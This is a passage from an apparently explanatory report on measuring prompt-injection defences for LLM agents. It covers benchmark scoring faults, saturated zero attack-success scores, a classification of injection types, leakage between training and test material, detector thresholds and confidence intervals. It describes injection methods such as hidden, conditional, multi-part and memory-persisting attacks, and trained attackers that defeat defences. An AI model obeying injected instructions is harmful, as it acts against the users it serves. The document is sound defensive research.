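Agent Security Bench had a more serious problem. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection for each sub-task, even if the agent had not chosen them. A real attacker has to get the agent to use such a tool, so adding it automatically made attacks easier. In the corrected version, the agent chooses from the full set of tools, which still includes the attacker's.

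The table gives the results without a defence before and after the corrections. The AgentDojo figures are plain averages over the four suites.

| Suite and model | Measure | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Benign utility | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Utility under attack | 60.9% | 72.2% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | ASR | 34.2% | 34.3% |
| Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | ASR | 67.5% | 9.3% |
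| Agent Security Bench, Llama 3.3 70B | ASR | 62.6% | 52.9% |
| Agent Security Bench, Qwen3 8B | ASR | 13.9% | 10.8% |

The AgentDojo corrections raised utility under attack by 11 points and left ASR almost unchanged. Earlier ASRs on AgentDojo are therefore still usable, but earlier claims about utility under attack need rechecking. In the original version, the audit's output filter appeared to raise GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 68.0%. In the corrected version, the filter raised it only from 72.2% to 72.6%.

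Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that most attack success on Agent Security Bench came from the forced tools. That fits GPT-4o much better than Llama, whose ASR fell by only ten points. When the filter removed injected text from the original version, GPT-4o's ASR fell to 16.3%, although it could still select the attacker's tools. Most of the original successes therefore needed both the forced tool and the injected text.

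The 16.3% attack success rate (ASR) that remains with the filter suggests another scoring fault. Some of the attacker's tools are harmless, so the filter doesn't remove text that recommends them, but the suite still counts any call to them as a successful attack. Shaw found a similar rule in another benchmark, where it inflated ASR even more.

AgentDojo's maintainers had been correcting errors before the audit. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo*, a log of changes to the software, lists fixes to task checks in several versions. One check on a Workspace attack sometimes recorded a failure when the agent had carried out the attack correctly, which made ASR too low. Another release fixed a calendar tool that calculated the wrong end time for rescheduled events. The software's version numbers (such as 0.1.15) are separate from the benchmark's, so researchers need to report both to make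 a result reproducible.

The audit's tables contain errors too. Its summary gives 73.6% as the original ASR on Agent Security Bench without a defence, but in the detailed results this figure comes from a run with markers around outside text. On the corrected AgentDojo, several Workspace results for Qwen3 32B match those for GPT-4o to two decimal places, including the margins of error. Somebody probably copied one set over the other. Neither error affects the GPT-4o results in the table above.

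### A score of zero

The audit's filter, called the Sanitizer, is simple. Whenever a tool returns something, a second model call compares it with the user's request, removes anything that looks like an injection and passes on the rest. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the same instructions for the filter on every suite and did not train a model. With GPT-4o, they obtained these results on the original versions:

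| Suite | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Benign utility without filter | Benign utility with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 34.2% | 0.01% | 83.0% | 67.7% |
| Agent Security Bench | 67.5% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The paper's main results give the AgentDojo score as 0.00%, but its detailed results give 0.01%, which corresponds to one successful attack in Workspace across three runs of the benchmark. The paper's claim of perfect security on all four suites is inconsistent with its figure of 16.3% on Agent Security Bench, even allowing for that suite's scoring fault.

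The filter's effect on utility is less clear. Benign utility on AgentDojo with the filter is 67.7% in the detailed results but 74.1% in the main results, a loss of either 15 or 9 points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine user tasks where utility had repeatedly dropped, and attributed two of the drops to the filter and seven to mistakes by the agent. But random mistakes should cause gains on some tasks as well as losses on others, so they do not easily explain a drop in the average.

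The near-zero ASR could mean that the filter is a strong defence. Undefended GPT-4o often followed the same injections, so the attacks were not harmless. The filter also worked with several other models. Memorisation of AgentDojo is unlikely to explain the result, because ASR stayed near zero when the filter ran on older models whose training data ended before the suite's release.

It could also mean that AgentDojo is saturated, meaning that its attacks no longer challenge a good defence. Its standard injections share a recognisable format, which a capable model can spot without being able to recognise injections in general. Other defences also score close to zero with GPT-4o. The audit lists published ASRs of 0% for CaMeL, 0.5% for PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injections, and 1.0% for MELON, which looks for suspicious tool calls. The suite can barely distinguish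 these defences, however much they differ against other attacks.

These explanations are compatible, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue for both. They recommend the filter as a baseline and also want harder tests. Four checks would help to show how much of a zero comes from the defence and how much from the benchmark:

- Run the same cases without the defence, to confirm that the attacks work at all.
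- Test a deliberately crude defence, such as a rule that deletes text in the benchmark's standard format. If it also scores zero, the benchmark cannot separate crude defences from good ones.
- Write new injections that differ from the old ones in kind, and keep them away from the people who tune the defence.
- Let an attacker respond to the defence.

The evidence so far suggests that saturation explains much of the zero success rate. The audit's own stronger attacks, covered in a later section, succeeded against the filter in about 30% of cases on the Slack suite.

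*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) shows that AgentDojo can also rank defences misleadingly before their attack success rates reach zero. The study used all 949 cases of AgentDojo version 1.2.1 to compare three ways of training the same model to resist injections. The researchers then trained an attacking model against each of the three resulting models and gave it up to ten attempts per case on a separate test called SEP.

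| Training method | ASR on AgentDojo | ASR on SEP with a trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 0.7% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 4.7% | 9.0% |

On AgentDojo, GRPO looks best, and Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD look about equally good. Against the trained attacker, SecOPD is far ahead. The tests use different tasks as well as different attacks, so the attacker may not explain the whole change in ranking. Peng and colleagues proposed SecOPD themselves, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the comparison.

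### Which injections the suites leave out

Researchers need to know what existing tests cover to design new ones that fill the gaps. *The Devil is in the Context* classifies injections by nine yes-or-no properties, taking into account the user's task and the system as well as the injected text. It applies them to nine suites: AgentDojo, IPIArena, LLMail-Inject, WASP, AgentPI, DualView, Sleeper Memory, Trojan Hippo and StepJack. The last column of the table names suites that include or focus on the less basic form of each property.

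| Property | Basic form | Other form | Suites with the other form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted, such as a stranger's email | Trusted, such as a colleague's email | DualView |
| Number of parts | One text contains the whole attack | Several texts each contain a part | StepJack |
| Visibility | The user can see it | The display hides it | WASP |
| Readability | A person can read it | A person must decode or translate it | Testers can encode existing attacks |
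| Condition | Always applies | Applies only in stated circumstances | Trojan Hippo |
| Lasting change | Affects the current session | Changes the agent's memory or settings | Sleeper Memory, Trojan Hippo |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it | AgentPI, part of AgentDojo |
| Effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of an action or reply | AgentPI, part of AgentDojo |
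| User's task | Disrupts it | Leaves it intact | Much of AgentDojo |

Most of the suites concentrate on visible, readable injections that come in one piece, apply unconditionally and leave no lasting change. The hotel advertisement in the first section fits that description, but it is also related to the user's task and changes only the content of the summary. AgentDojo has some attacks of that kind, including one meant to make the agent praise a particular hotel.

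LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 distinct attack texts from a public competition but only four scenarios, so the wording varies far more than the attackers' goals. BIPIA has the same problem on a smaller scale.

The gaps are larger for combinations of properties. Nine properties form 36 pairs with four possible combinations each, or 144 in total. The nine suites together miss 19 of these (13%). Of the 36 combinations that pair two less basic forms, they miss 15 (42%). A combination counts as covered if it appears in a single case, so even the covered ones may have had little testing. Suites outside these nine might fill some of the gaps.

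A defence's score can depend on the mix of attack types in the suite. AgentDojo's tool filter, which withholds tools that the user's task doesn't need, works well if the user wants to read something and the attacker wants to send or change something. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack in only 17% of the original cases. With the filter in place, 7.5% of attacks succeeded. The filter would have offered much less protection in a suite where most attacks needed only the tools for the user's task.

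*The Devil is in the Context* tested the effect of changing the mix. It took one injection for each of Workspace's 40 user tasks and used a language model to rewrite each case. The new injections were conditional, related to the user's task, and aimed only at the content of an action or reply. Without a defence, seven of the 40 new attacks succeeded (the 17.5% given in the first section). CaMeL allowed one success and MELON allowed eight, although MELON's published ASR on AgentDojo was 1.0%. With only 40 cases, the difference between seven and eight is too small to be meaningful, but MELON gave no visible benefit on this set.

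The experiment changed three properties at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. A model checked whether the rewritten cases had the requested properties, using the same automated procedure that the paper proposes for classifying suites. Human checks and a larger set of cases would make the result more convincing.

The newer suites cover specific things that AgentDojo omits, but none of them replaces it. Workspace Plus adds attacks that try to run commands on the user's computer. Sleeper Memory and Trojan Hippo test whether an injection can affect later sessions, which AgentDojo cannot test because each of its cases starts afresh. StepJack spreads an attack over several pieces of content. Developers can choose among these suites according to what their product does. The memory tests, for example, are needed only for agents with long-term memory.

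## Separating training material from test material

Developers build some defences by training a model or detector on many example injections. If they then measure ASR on the same injections, a low score is very weak evidence that the defence will stop others. A filter that stored every training injection and deleted exact copies would score 0% on its training set and stop nothing else. Trained models are less crude, but they can still learn patterns in the training set, such as a recurring phrase, that won't appear in real attacks. Testers therefore need held-out material, which nobody has used to build, train or tune the defence.

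### What to hold out

A test case has several parts, and testers can make any of them new. The table orders the tests roughly from weakest to strongest, with the hotel email from the first section as the example.

| New in the test | Example | What a low ASR then supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The restaurant advertisement, rephrased | The defence does not rely on exact phrases |
| Instruction | An advertisement for a taxi firm | It handles other requests of a type it has seen |
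| Attack type | A fraud attempt, after training on advertisements | It handles some types it has not seen |
| Carrier document | An email that did not appear in training | It does not depend on particular documents |
| User task | Help with code, after training on emails | It works in another use of the assistant |
| Whole dataset | Documents and instructions that other people collected | It does not depend on the habits of one collection |
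| Attack method | Automated search, after training on hand-written attacks | It resists a way of attacking that was not in its training |

The order is approximate because the parts are independent. Testing new documents with old instructions is different from testing old documents with new instructions, so neither result can replace the other.

Testing with a new attack method comes last because real attackers choose their method after developers finish training. Peng and colleagues compared three trained models that all did well on AgentDojo's standard attacks, but two of them lost most cases to a trained attacker on another test. Attack developers also need held-out material so that they can test an attack on tasks it wasn't tuned on.

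### How BIPIA divides its material

Yi and colleagues built BIPIA with a training half and a test half, and divided attack types and documents between them.

| Part | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Text attack types | 15 | 15 others |
| Code attack types | 10 | 10 others |
| Web articles, tables and texts to summarise | 900 of each | 100 others of each |
| Emails and code samples | 50 of each | 50 others of each |
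| User tasks | 5 | The same 5 |
| Positions | 3 | The same 3 |
| Prompt format | Markers and a reminder | The same |
| Prompts | 626,250 | 86,250 |

The best-performing trained version of Vicuna-7B, which had an ASR of 0.53%, was therefore tested on new attack types and new documents, but with the same user tasks and prompt format as in training. The score supports the claim that training on some types of attack protects against others under those conditions. It is weak evidence about a product that formats its prompts differently or does a sixth kind of task.

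The attack types used for training and testing are also similar. Each of BIPIA's three groups of text attacks supplies five types to training and five to testing. Among the attacks that spoil the answer, for example, one training type makes the model answer in anagrams, and one test type makes it write backwards. A model that has learned to refuse one may well refuse the other. Keeping a whole group out of training would make the test harder.

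Code questions make up 8.7% of the test prompts but only 1.2% of the training prompts, because the documents were divided unevenly, with 90% of those for the three large text tasks going into training. The shortage of code questions in training may have contributed to the high ASR on code (22.44%) of the version trained on Vicuna-7B's own answers. It can't be the whole explanation, since the version trained on GPT-4's answers had the same mix of prompts and an ASR on code of 1.29%.

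The paper mentions no validation set, a portion of the material kept separate from the training and test sets for choosing between versions. Yi and colleagues compare three sources of training answers by their test scores, so the best of the three may look slightly better than it is. With only three candidates, this effect is far too small to explain a fall from 12.37% to 0.53%.

### A defence tested on borrowed instructions

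*Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) went further than BIPIA by taking the instructions for each stage from a different source. Its defence, ERASE, protects multimodal models, which accept images, audio and video as well as text. An attacker might add a strip of text to a picture or a spoken instruction to a recording. During training, one copy of the model receives the attacked file and learns to answer like a second copy, which receives the same file with the injection blanked out.

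| Stage | Source of the injected instructions |
|---|---|
| Training | Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers |
| Validation | Eight classification tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding |
| Original test | Requests to output a random string |
| Additional test | BIPIA's 75 text instructions for testing |

The additional test turned out to be important. These are the ASRs for audio attacks on the larger of two models, counting partial compliance as a success:

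| Defence | Random strings | BIPIA instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 59.2% |
| ARGUS | 0.2% | 7.7% |
| SecOPD | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ERASE | 0.0% | 0.2% |

ERASE and ARGUS, an earlier defence that adjusts the model's internal activity, differ by two cases in 1,000 on the random strings and by 75 on BIPIA's instructions. A developer comparing only ASRs on the original test would have seen almost no difference, although ERASE answered far more of the users' questions correctly under attack (63.4%, compared with 35.2% for ARGUS). The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because the BIPIA attacks also worked much better on the undefended model, and because a language model judged whether they succeeded, whereas success on the original test depends on a known string.

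The paper is unusually open about the overlap between its training and test material. It counts media files as well as test cases, which shows that the 1,000 audio cases in each test come from only 167 recordings. It also reports that one audio file and one video file appear in both training and validation, with different questions. Neither test shares a file with training or validation. Hong and colleagues say they compared file paths rather than contents, so they would have missed a second copy of a recording under another name. One shared file among 1,352 training recordings hardly matters, and readers can check this because the paper gives both numbers.

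The two tests use the same 1,000 user questions and clean files for each medium and differ only in their injections. This makes them good for comparing the two kinds of injection, but it also means that they are not independent. If the recordings happened to be easy to understand, utility would look too high in both tests, and the additional test would not reveal the problem. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and call the tests paired evaluations.

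Training and testing draw their clean media from the same collections, and in both, the injections always occupy a separate region of the file. Readers would also want to know whether the phrase that introduces the BIPIA instructions is among the 442 introductory phrases used in training. The results support a claim about new instructions in familiar kinds of media, but they don't cover adaptive attacks, which the paper lists as untested.

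Utility, like ASR, needs to be measured on held-out material. With the smaller model, ARGUS hardly affected accuracy on the benchmark's clean audio questions (59.4%, compared with 60.6% for the undefended model). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 3.3% because a filter in ARGUS rejected 96% of the replies. ERASE scored 75.7%. Hong and colleagues ran ARGUS, a competitor to their own defence, themselves. On tests like GSM8K they approximated it by applying its filter to replies generated beforehand, so its developers might get a better result. A test limited to the original benchmark would still have missed the drop in accuracy on GSM8K.

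### Detectors on unfamiliar material

Researchers can easily study how a new source affects a detector, because they can change the documents and the instructions separately. Wen and colleagues trained their detector on just 200 texts. Half were clean Wikipedia articles, and half were Wikipedia articles with an inserted instruction from LaMini, a collection of 2.58 million instructions. They tested it on 2,000 texts from each of four combinations of document and instruction sources. The table gives error rates, calculated from the published accuracies, for this detector and for a language model they fine-tuned to do the same job.

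| Test material | Wen and colleagues' detector | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia with LaMini (as in training) | 0.40% | 0.95% |
| Wikipedia with BIPIA | 0.55% | 2.60% |
| News with LaMini | 1.65% | 4.25% |
| News with BIPIA | 3.10% | 8.30% |

For both detectors, new documents caused more errors than new instructions, and the two together caused the most. The detectors were also much harder to tell apart on familiar material, where they made 8 and 19 errors, than on news articles with BIPIA instructions, where they made 62 and 166.

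The rise in errors from 0.40% to 3.10% overstates the effect of an unfamiliar source, because the news articles were also harder. When Wen and colleagues trained and tested the detector on news articles with BIPIA instructions, it still made errors on 1.95% of texts. By that comparison, unfamiliarity accounts for 1.15 of the 2.70 percentage points and the difficulty of the material for the other 1.55. Most studies that report a drop in performance on new data lack this control.

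The detector also reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's ASR on the BIPIA benchmark to 0.12%, without any training on BIPIA. This test separates training and test material more strictly than the test of the trained Vicuna models, which were trained on BIPIA's training half. However, the paper reports accuracy and ASR rather than a false positive rate on BIPIA's clean documents, so it is unclear how many harmless emails the detector would discard.

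### PromptShield and a detector that reversed its errors

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) split the material in their *PromptShield* detector benchmark by source dataset. The training set includes Alpaca and attacks from a public hacking competition, while the evaluation set includes four other collections of clean text and attacks built on different datasets. As far as they could establish, the evaluation set does not overlap with the training data of the main competing detectors. They trained their own detectors on the training set and compared them with existing ones on about 24,000 evaluation cases.

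| Detector | Attacks missed at a 1% false positive rate | Attacks missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 5.2% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 56.8% | 68.6% |
| InjecGuard | 79.6% | 93.4% |
| PromptGuard | 87.2% | 90.6% |

In Meta's own evaluation, PromptGuard missed 29% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, a third of the miss rate here. The contrast is even greater with the tests by Jia and colleagues, in which PromptGuard caught every contaminated sample but wrongly flagged 89% of the clean ones. On PromptShield, at its standard threshold, it missed 77% of attacks and flagged only 2.9% of clean texts. Someone who had read only one of these studies would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which kind of error to expect. Part of the difference may arise because PromptGuard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks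 (attempts to get round a model's safety training), and Jacob and colleagues counted only the injection label.

PromptShield's own detectors had some advantages over the others. Many of the attacks in both the training and evaluation parts of the benchmark were produced by the same four strategies, using the same software. Alpaca, used for training, and databricks-dolly, used for evaluation, are also similar in structure, according to the paper. The 5.2% error rate therefore applies to new datasets with familiar attack strategies. Model size also matters, since the smaller PromptShield detector was trained on the same material and missed more than half of the attacks.

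The clean text in the training data also needs variety. When Jacob and colleagues left out chat messages, the detector raised more false alarms on chat messages in the test. Adding them back reduced the share of attacks caught in application data from 70.9% to 53.7% at the strictest threshold.

### Thresholds that do not travel

A threshold chosen on one source may not suit another. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested this with released detectors, setting each one's threshold to flag 1% of the clean prompts in one public collection and then keeping it fixed for other material. "Source" here refers to the data used to set the threshold, not the data used to train the detector. Two of the new test sets used BIPIA documents, one with instructions involving fraud or misinformation and one with instructions that changed the form of the answer.

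| Detector | Missed, threshold source | Missed, BIPIA fraud and misinformation | Missed, BIPIA changes of form | False positives, BIPIA documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked to judge | 31.2% | 46.7% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

The intended false positive rate was 1%, but the actual rate on BIPIA's documents ranged from 0.1% to 39.7%, which makes the miss rates misleading. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 21.7% of fraud and misinformation attacks, a smaller share than on the source collection, but it also flagged one clean document in seven. When Biswas reset its threshold to flag 1% of BIPIA's clean documents, it missed 68.3% of these attacks.

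Resetting the threshold helps only if the detector ranks attacks above clean documents. ProtectAI v2 had an AUC of 0.42 on the attacks that change the answer's form, slightly worse than guessing, and missed 99.3% of them after the reset. The Qwen model had an AUC of 0.91 on the same attacks, so its 80.5% miss rate came mostly from a threshold that was too high for this material. The released detectors did better on jailbreak prompts, catching between 86% and 99% of them.

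Some of the misses recorded on BIPIA could be injections that the detector never received. The study cut inputs to 512 tokens (word fragments, each roughly three-quarters of an English word) and placed the injections at the end of the documents, so the cut could have removed the injection from a long document. Biswas reports a length check to rule this out, covering 250 inputs with a median of 19 tokens. That is about 14 words, too short for most emails with an instruction attached, and 250 is also the total number of attack instructions in BIPIA, so the check may have measured the instructions without their documents. The large false positive rates are unaffected because they come from clean documents.

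### How test material leaks into a defence

Leakage is any way that information from the test set reaches the defence before the test. The simplest route is a near-duplicate, such as two copies of an email with different dates. Researchers often look for near-duplicates by cutting texts into short overlapping chunks and calculating the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct chunks two texts share divided by the total number of distinct chunks across the two. Biswas treated texts with a similarity of at least 0.8 as near-duplicates and found none between the three collections checked. But within the collection used to set the thresholds, 4.4% of items had a near-duplicate, so a random split of that collection could put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets.

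Injected instructions should be checked for duplicates separately, because a check on whole prompts can miss repeated injections. Suppose each document has 200 chunks and each instruction has 20. Two prompts with the same instruction in different documents share 20 of 420 distinct chunks, a similarity of 0.05, so the check treats them as unrelated. Two prompts with the same document and different instructions share 200 of 240, a similarity of 0.83, and are counted as duplicates.

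Shared templates are harder to find because texts built from the same template can differ in most of their words. If one program produced the attacks for both training and testing, a detector can learn patterns specific to that program. Jacob and colleagues reduced this risk by using 10 linking phrases in the training attacks and 11 different ones in the evaluation attacks, although the underlying strategies stayed the same.

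A detector can also learn to recognise the source of a text instead of the injection. Biswas discarded an early experiment because a detector trained on one collection flagged nearly every document from another, clean or not. Wen and colleagues made their contaminated texts by inserting instructions into clean ones from the same collection, so a text's source did not indicate whether it was contaminated.

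Public test sets can end up in a language model's pretraining data. BIPIA's instructions have been online since 2023, alongside a paper that describes them as attacks. A model trained on both might recognise those instructions without being better at recognising new attacks. Because developers rarely publish their pretraining data, outsiders can seldom check this directly. They can instead test models whose training ended before the test set's release, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did for AgentDojo, or write new cases of similar difficulty and see whether ASR rises.

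Tuning is the least visible way for test material to influence a defence. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a defensive prompt, each with a true ASR of 5%, and tries them all on 75 test instructions. Any one version has a 2.1% chance of blocking all 75 (0.95⁷⁵). If the results are independent, there is a 35% chance that at least one version blocks every attack and an 89% chance that at least one lets through at most one attack. A developer who picks the best version would probably report an ASR of 0% or 1.3%, even though its true ASR is 5%. In practice, the versions would tend to fail on the same instructions, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

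Setting a detector's threshold on the test data creates the same problem. Jacob and colleagues did this for every detector, which guarantees a false positive rate close to the target. They write that they should have used the validation data and recommend that others do so. Their comparison between detectors is still fair, because they set every threshold the same way. But the 5.2% miss rate is for a detector whose threshold was fitted to the test data, and a company installing it would have to set the threshold without seeing the inputs it will receive.

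Making even small design choices on the test set can inflate a score. Wen and colleagues used validation data to choose which layer of the model to read. Their method also pairs each document with a fixed one-word or two-word reply, and accuracy on news articles with BIPIA instructions ranged from 95.15% to 96.90% across four candidate replies. If they had chosen the reply using that test set, the choice could have added up to 1.75 percentage points to the score.

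### A procedure for dividing the material

Most of these problems are avoidable if the division comes before any training. Five steps cover the main risks:

1. Group the material by source. Record where each instruction, document and template came from, and put items with a common origin in one group. The five instructions of one BIPIA attack type belong together, as do all the questions about one recording.

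2. Divide the groups, keeping each one whole. A random split of finished prompts fails badly on a set like BIPIA, where each text instruction appears in 1,050 test prompts and would land on both sides. Instructions and documents need separate divisions, and the prompts should combine only items from the same side. This wastes material. BIPIA's web task could have had 450,000 prompts, and the division leaves 225,000. The unused combinations are still useful for finding out whether new instructions or new documents cause more failures.

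3. Remove near-duplicates across the division, checking instructions, documents and templates separately. It is better to delete the training copy than the test copy, because the test set then stays the same for everyone who uses it.

4. Tune on validation data, including thresholds, prompts, training length and the choice between versions. The validation data should preferably come from a third source. A random sample of the training data, such as the 1,000 cases that Jacob and colleagues set aside, can show when to stop training, but a threshold chosen on it may fail on unfamiliar text. The GLUE tasks in *Erase the Injected Region* come closer to what is needed.

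5. Open the test set once, after fixing the defence, the threshold and the judge. If the result is disappointing and the developers change the defence, the old test set becomes validation data and they need a new one. The published result should list what training and testing still had in common, including user tasks, positions, prompt format and attack method.

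## What a score on a few dozen independent cases can show

A strict division of the material makes a test fairer but leaves fewer cases to test on, which makes the score more uncertain. We can calculate that uncertainty under two assumptions. The first is that the cases are a random sample from the population of interest, such as all injected instructions of a certain kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a super-population because it is hypothetical and nobody sees all of it. The second is that the cases are independent, so that success in one doesn't change the chance of success in another.

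Real test sets don't fully meet either assumption. Nobody can draw at random from all possible injections. Test sets also contain related cases, such as BIPIA's groups of five instructions per attack type, which usually make a score less certain than the formulas below suggest. The results in this section are therefore close to a best case.

### The standard error of a rate

Suppose attacks of a certain kind succeed against a defence at a true rate p. Each test case scores 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A score of this kind has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The measured ASR is the average of n such scores, and averaging n independent scores divides their variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

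standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Testers don't know p, so they use the measured rate instead. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of it, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. If 15 of 75 attacks succeed, the ASR is 20%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points and the interval runs from 11% to 29%. Since n is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases.

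Running the same cases again helps less than adding new ones. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part due to the choice of cases and a part due to randomness in the model's replies, and repetition reduces only the second. In his example, where the cases' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each case twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

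### Where the usual interval breaks down

If no attack succeeds, the measured rate and its standard error are both 0, so the confidence interval computed from them is 0% to 0%. If every attack succeeds, the interval is 100% to 100%. Taken literally, such an interval would mean that a defence that blocks three attacks out of three has a true attack success rate of exactly zero.

The interval can also include impossible values. A detector that sorts 18 of 20 documents correctly has a measured accuracy of 90% and an interval of 77% to 103%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent scores are approximately normally distributed.)

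Both faults arise from calculating the standard error at the measured rate. The Wilson interval avoids this by trying every possible true rate p. It keeps those for which the measured rate, r, lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that p itself implies. The limits are the two solutions of

(r − p)² = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ n, with z = 1.96

Solving for p gives an interval with this centre and half-width:

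centre = (r + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)

For 18 out of 20, r is 0.9 and z²/n is 0.192. The centre is (0.9 + 0.096) ÷ 1.192 = 0.836 and the half-width is 0.137, so the interval runs from 70% to 97%. Its centre is below 90% because the formula moves the measured rate towards 50%, as if the test had about four more cases, half of them correct. This shift gets smaller as the number of cases increases.

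| Correct | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77–103% | 70–97% |
| 45 of 50 | 82–98% | 79–96% |
| 450 of 500 | 87–93% | 87–92% |

All three detectors have a measured accuracy of 90%. The one tested on 20 documents could easily misclassify about a quarter of documents in general, but the one tested on 500 is unlikely to.

### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. It contains every rate at which a count at least as high as the one measured, and a count at least as low, would each have a probability of at least 2.5%. This guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, but it usually makes them wider than necessary.

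A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believes about the rate before the test. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after s successes and f failures the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and its middle 95% is the interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals in the same way.

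| Method | 18 of 20 correct | 0 of 75 attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77–103% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 70–97% | 0–4.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68–99% | 0–4.8% |
| Beta posterior | 70–97% | 0.03–4.7% |

The last three methods nearly agree, so the choice among them matters much less than avoiding the first.

### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often each kind of interval contains the true rate, which is called its coverage. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases), for a total of 80,000 results. They calculated intervals for each result by each method and checked whether they contained the true rate. Repeating the experiment five times with new random numbers changed the coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

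At 100 cases, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper shows the results for smaller tests as graphs, but their approximate values can be calculated from the design. When all true rates are equally likely, so is every possible number of successes. A test with three cases therefore ends in 0 or 3 successes half the time, and the normal interval then has no width and misses the true rate. Repeating this calculation for the other counts shows that normal intervals contain the true rate about 50% of the time for 3 cases, 77% for 10 and 87% for 30. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every test size.

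The normal interval does even worse for strong defences, whose true ASR is near zero. If the true ASR is 2% and there are 75 cases, there is a 22% chance (0.98⁷⁵) that no attack succeeds. The interval then shrinks to the single point 0%, so a nominal 95% interval misses the true rate at least 22% of the time.

Bootstrap intervals also did badly. A bootstrap draws thousands of new sets of cases at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and measures how much the score varies between sets. If no attack succeeded in the original cases, none succeeds in any redrawn set, and the interval again has no width. Bootstraps are still common in injection research. *Beyond Instruction Override* (90 cases) and *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, both use them. The method suits their designs, in which each case produces several related results, but it is unreliable for any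 rate close to 0% or 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate and Bayesian intervals for comparing two systems. They found no sample size at which the normal interval suddenly becomes safe. Miller recommends the normal interval and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages, but he assumes many questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

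In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also finds by simulation that bootstraps are unreliable below 100 cases, but adds that Bowyer and colleagues' method for paired comparisons deteriorates above about 125. The method generates 10,000 sets of possible true rates without using the data, then gives more weight to those that fit the data. With more data, fewer sets fit well, which probably explains the problem. Arawjo's own software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

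### When no attack succeeds

For a result of zero, there is a simpler calculation that needs no normal approximation. If the true ASR is p, the chance that all n independent attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can look for the rate at which this chance is only 5%, because any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. For all but the smallest tests, it is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

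| Cases, with no successful attack | Upper bound on the true ASR | 3 ÷ n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 75 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The developer whose defence blocked all 75 instructions can therefore claim that the true ASR is probably below 3.9%, if the instructions are independent and representative. This is a useful result, given that the undefended ASR was 60%, but it is too weak to support advertising that fewer than one attack in 100 gets through. That claim would take 299 cases without a single success. One success among the 75 would raise the bound from 3.9% to 6.2%.

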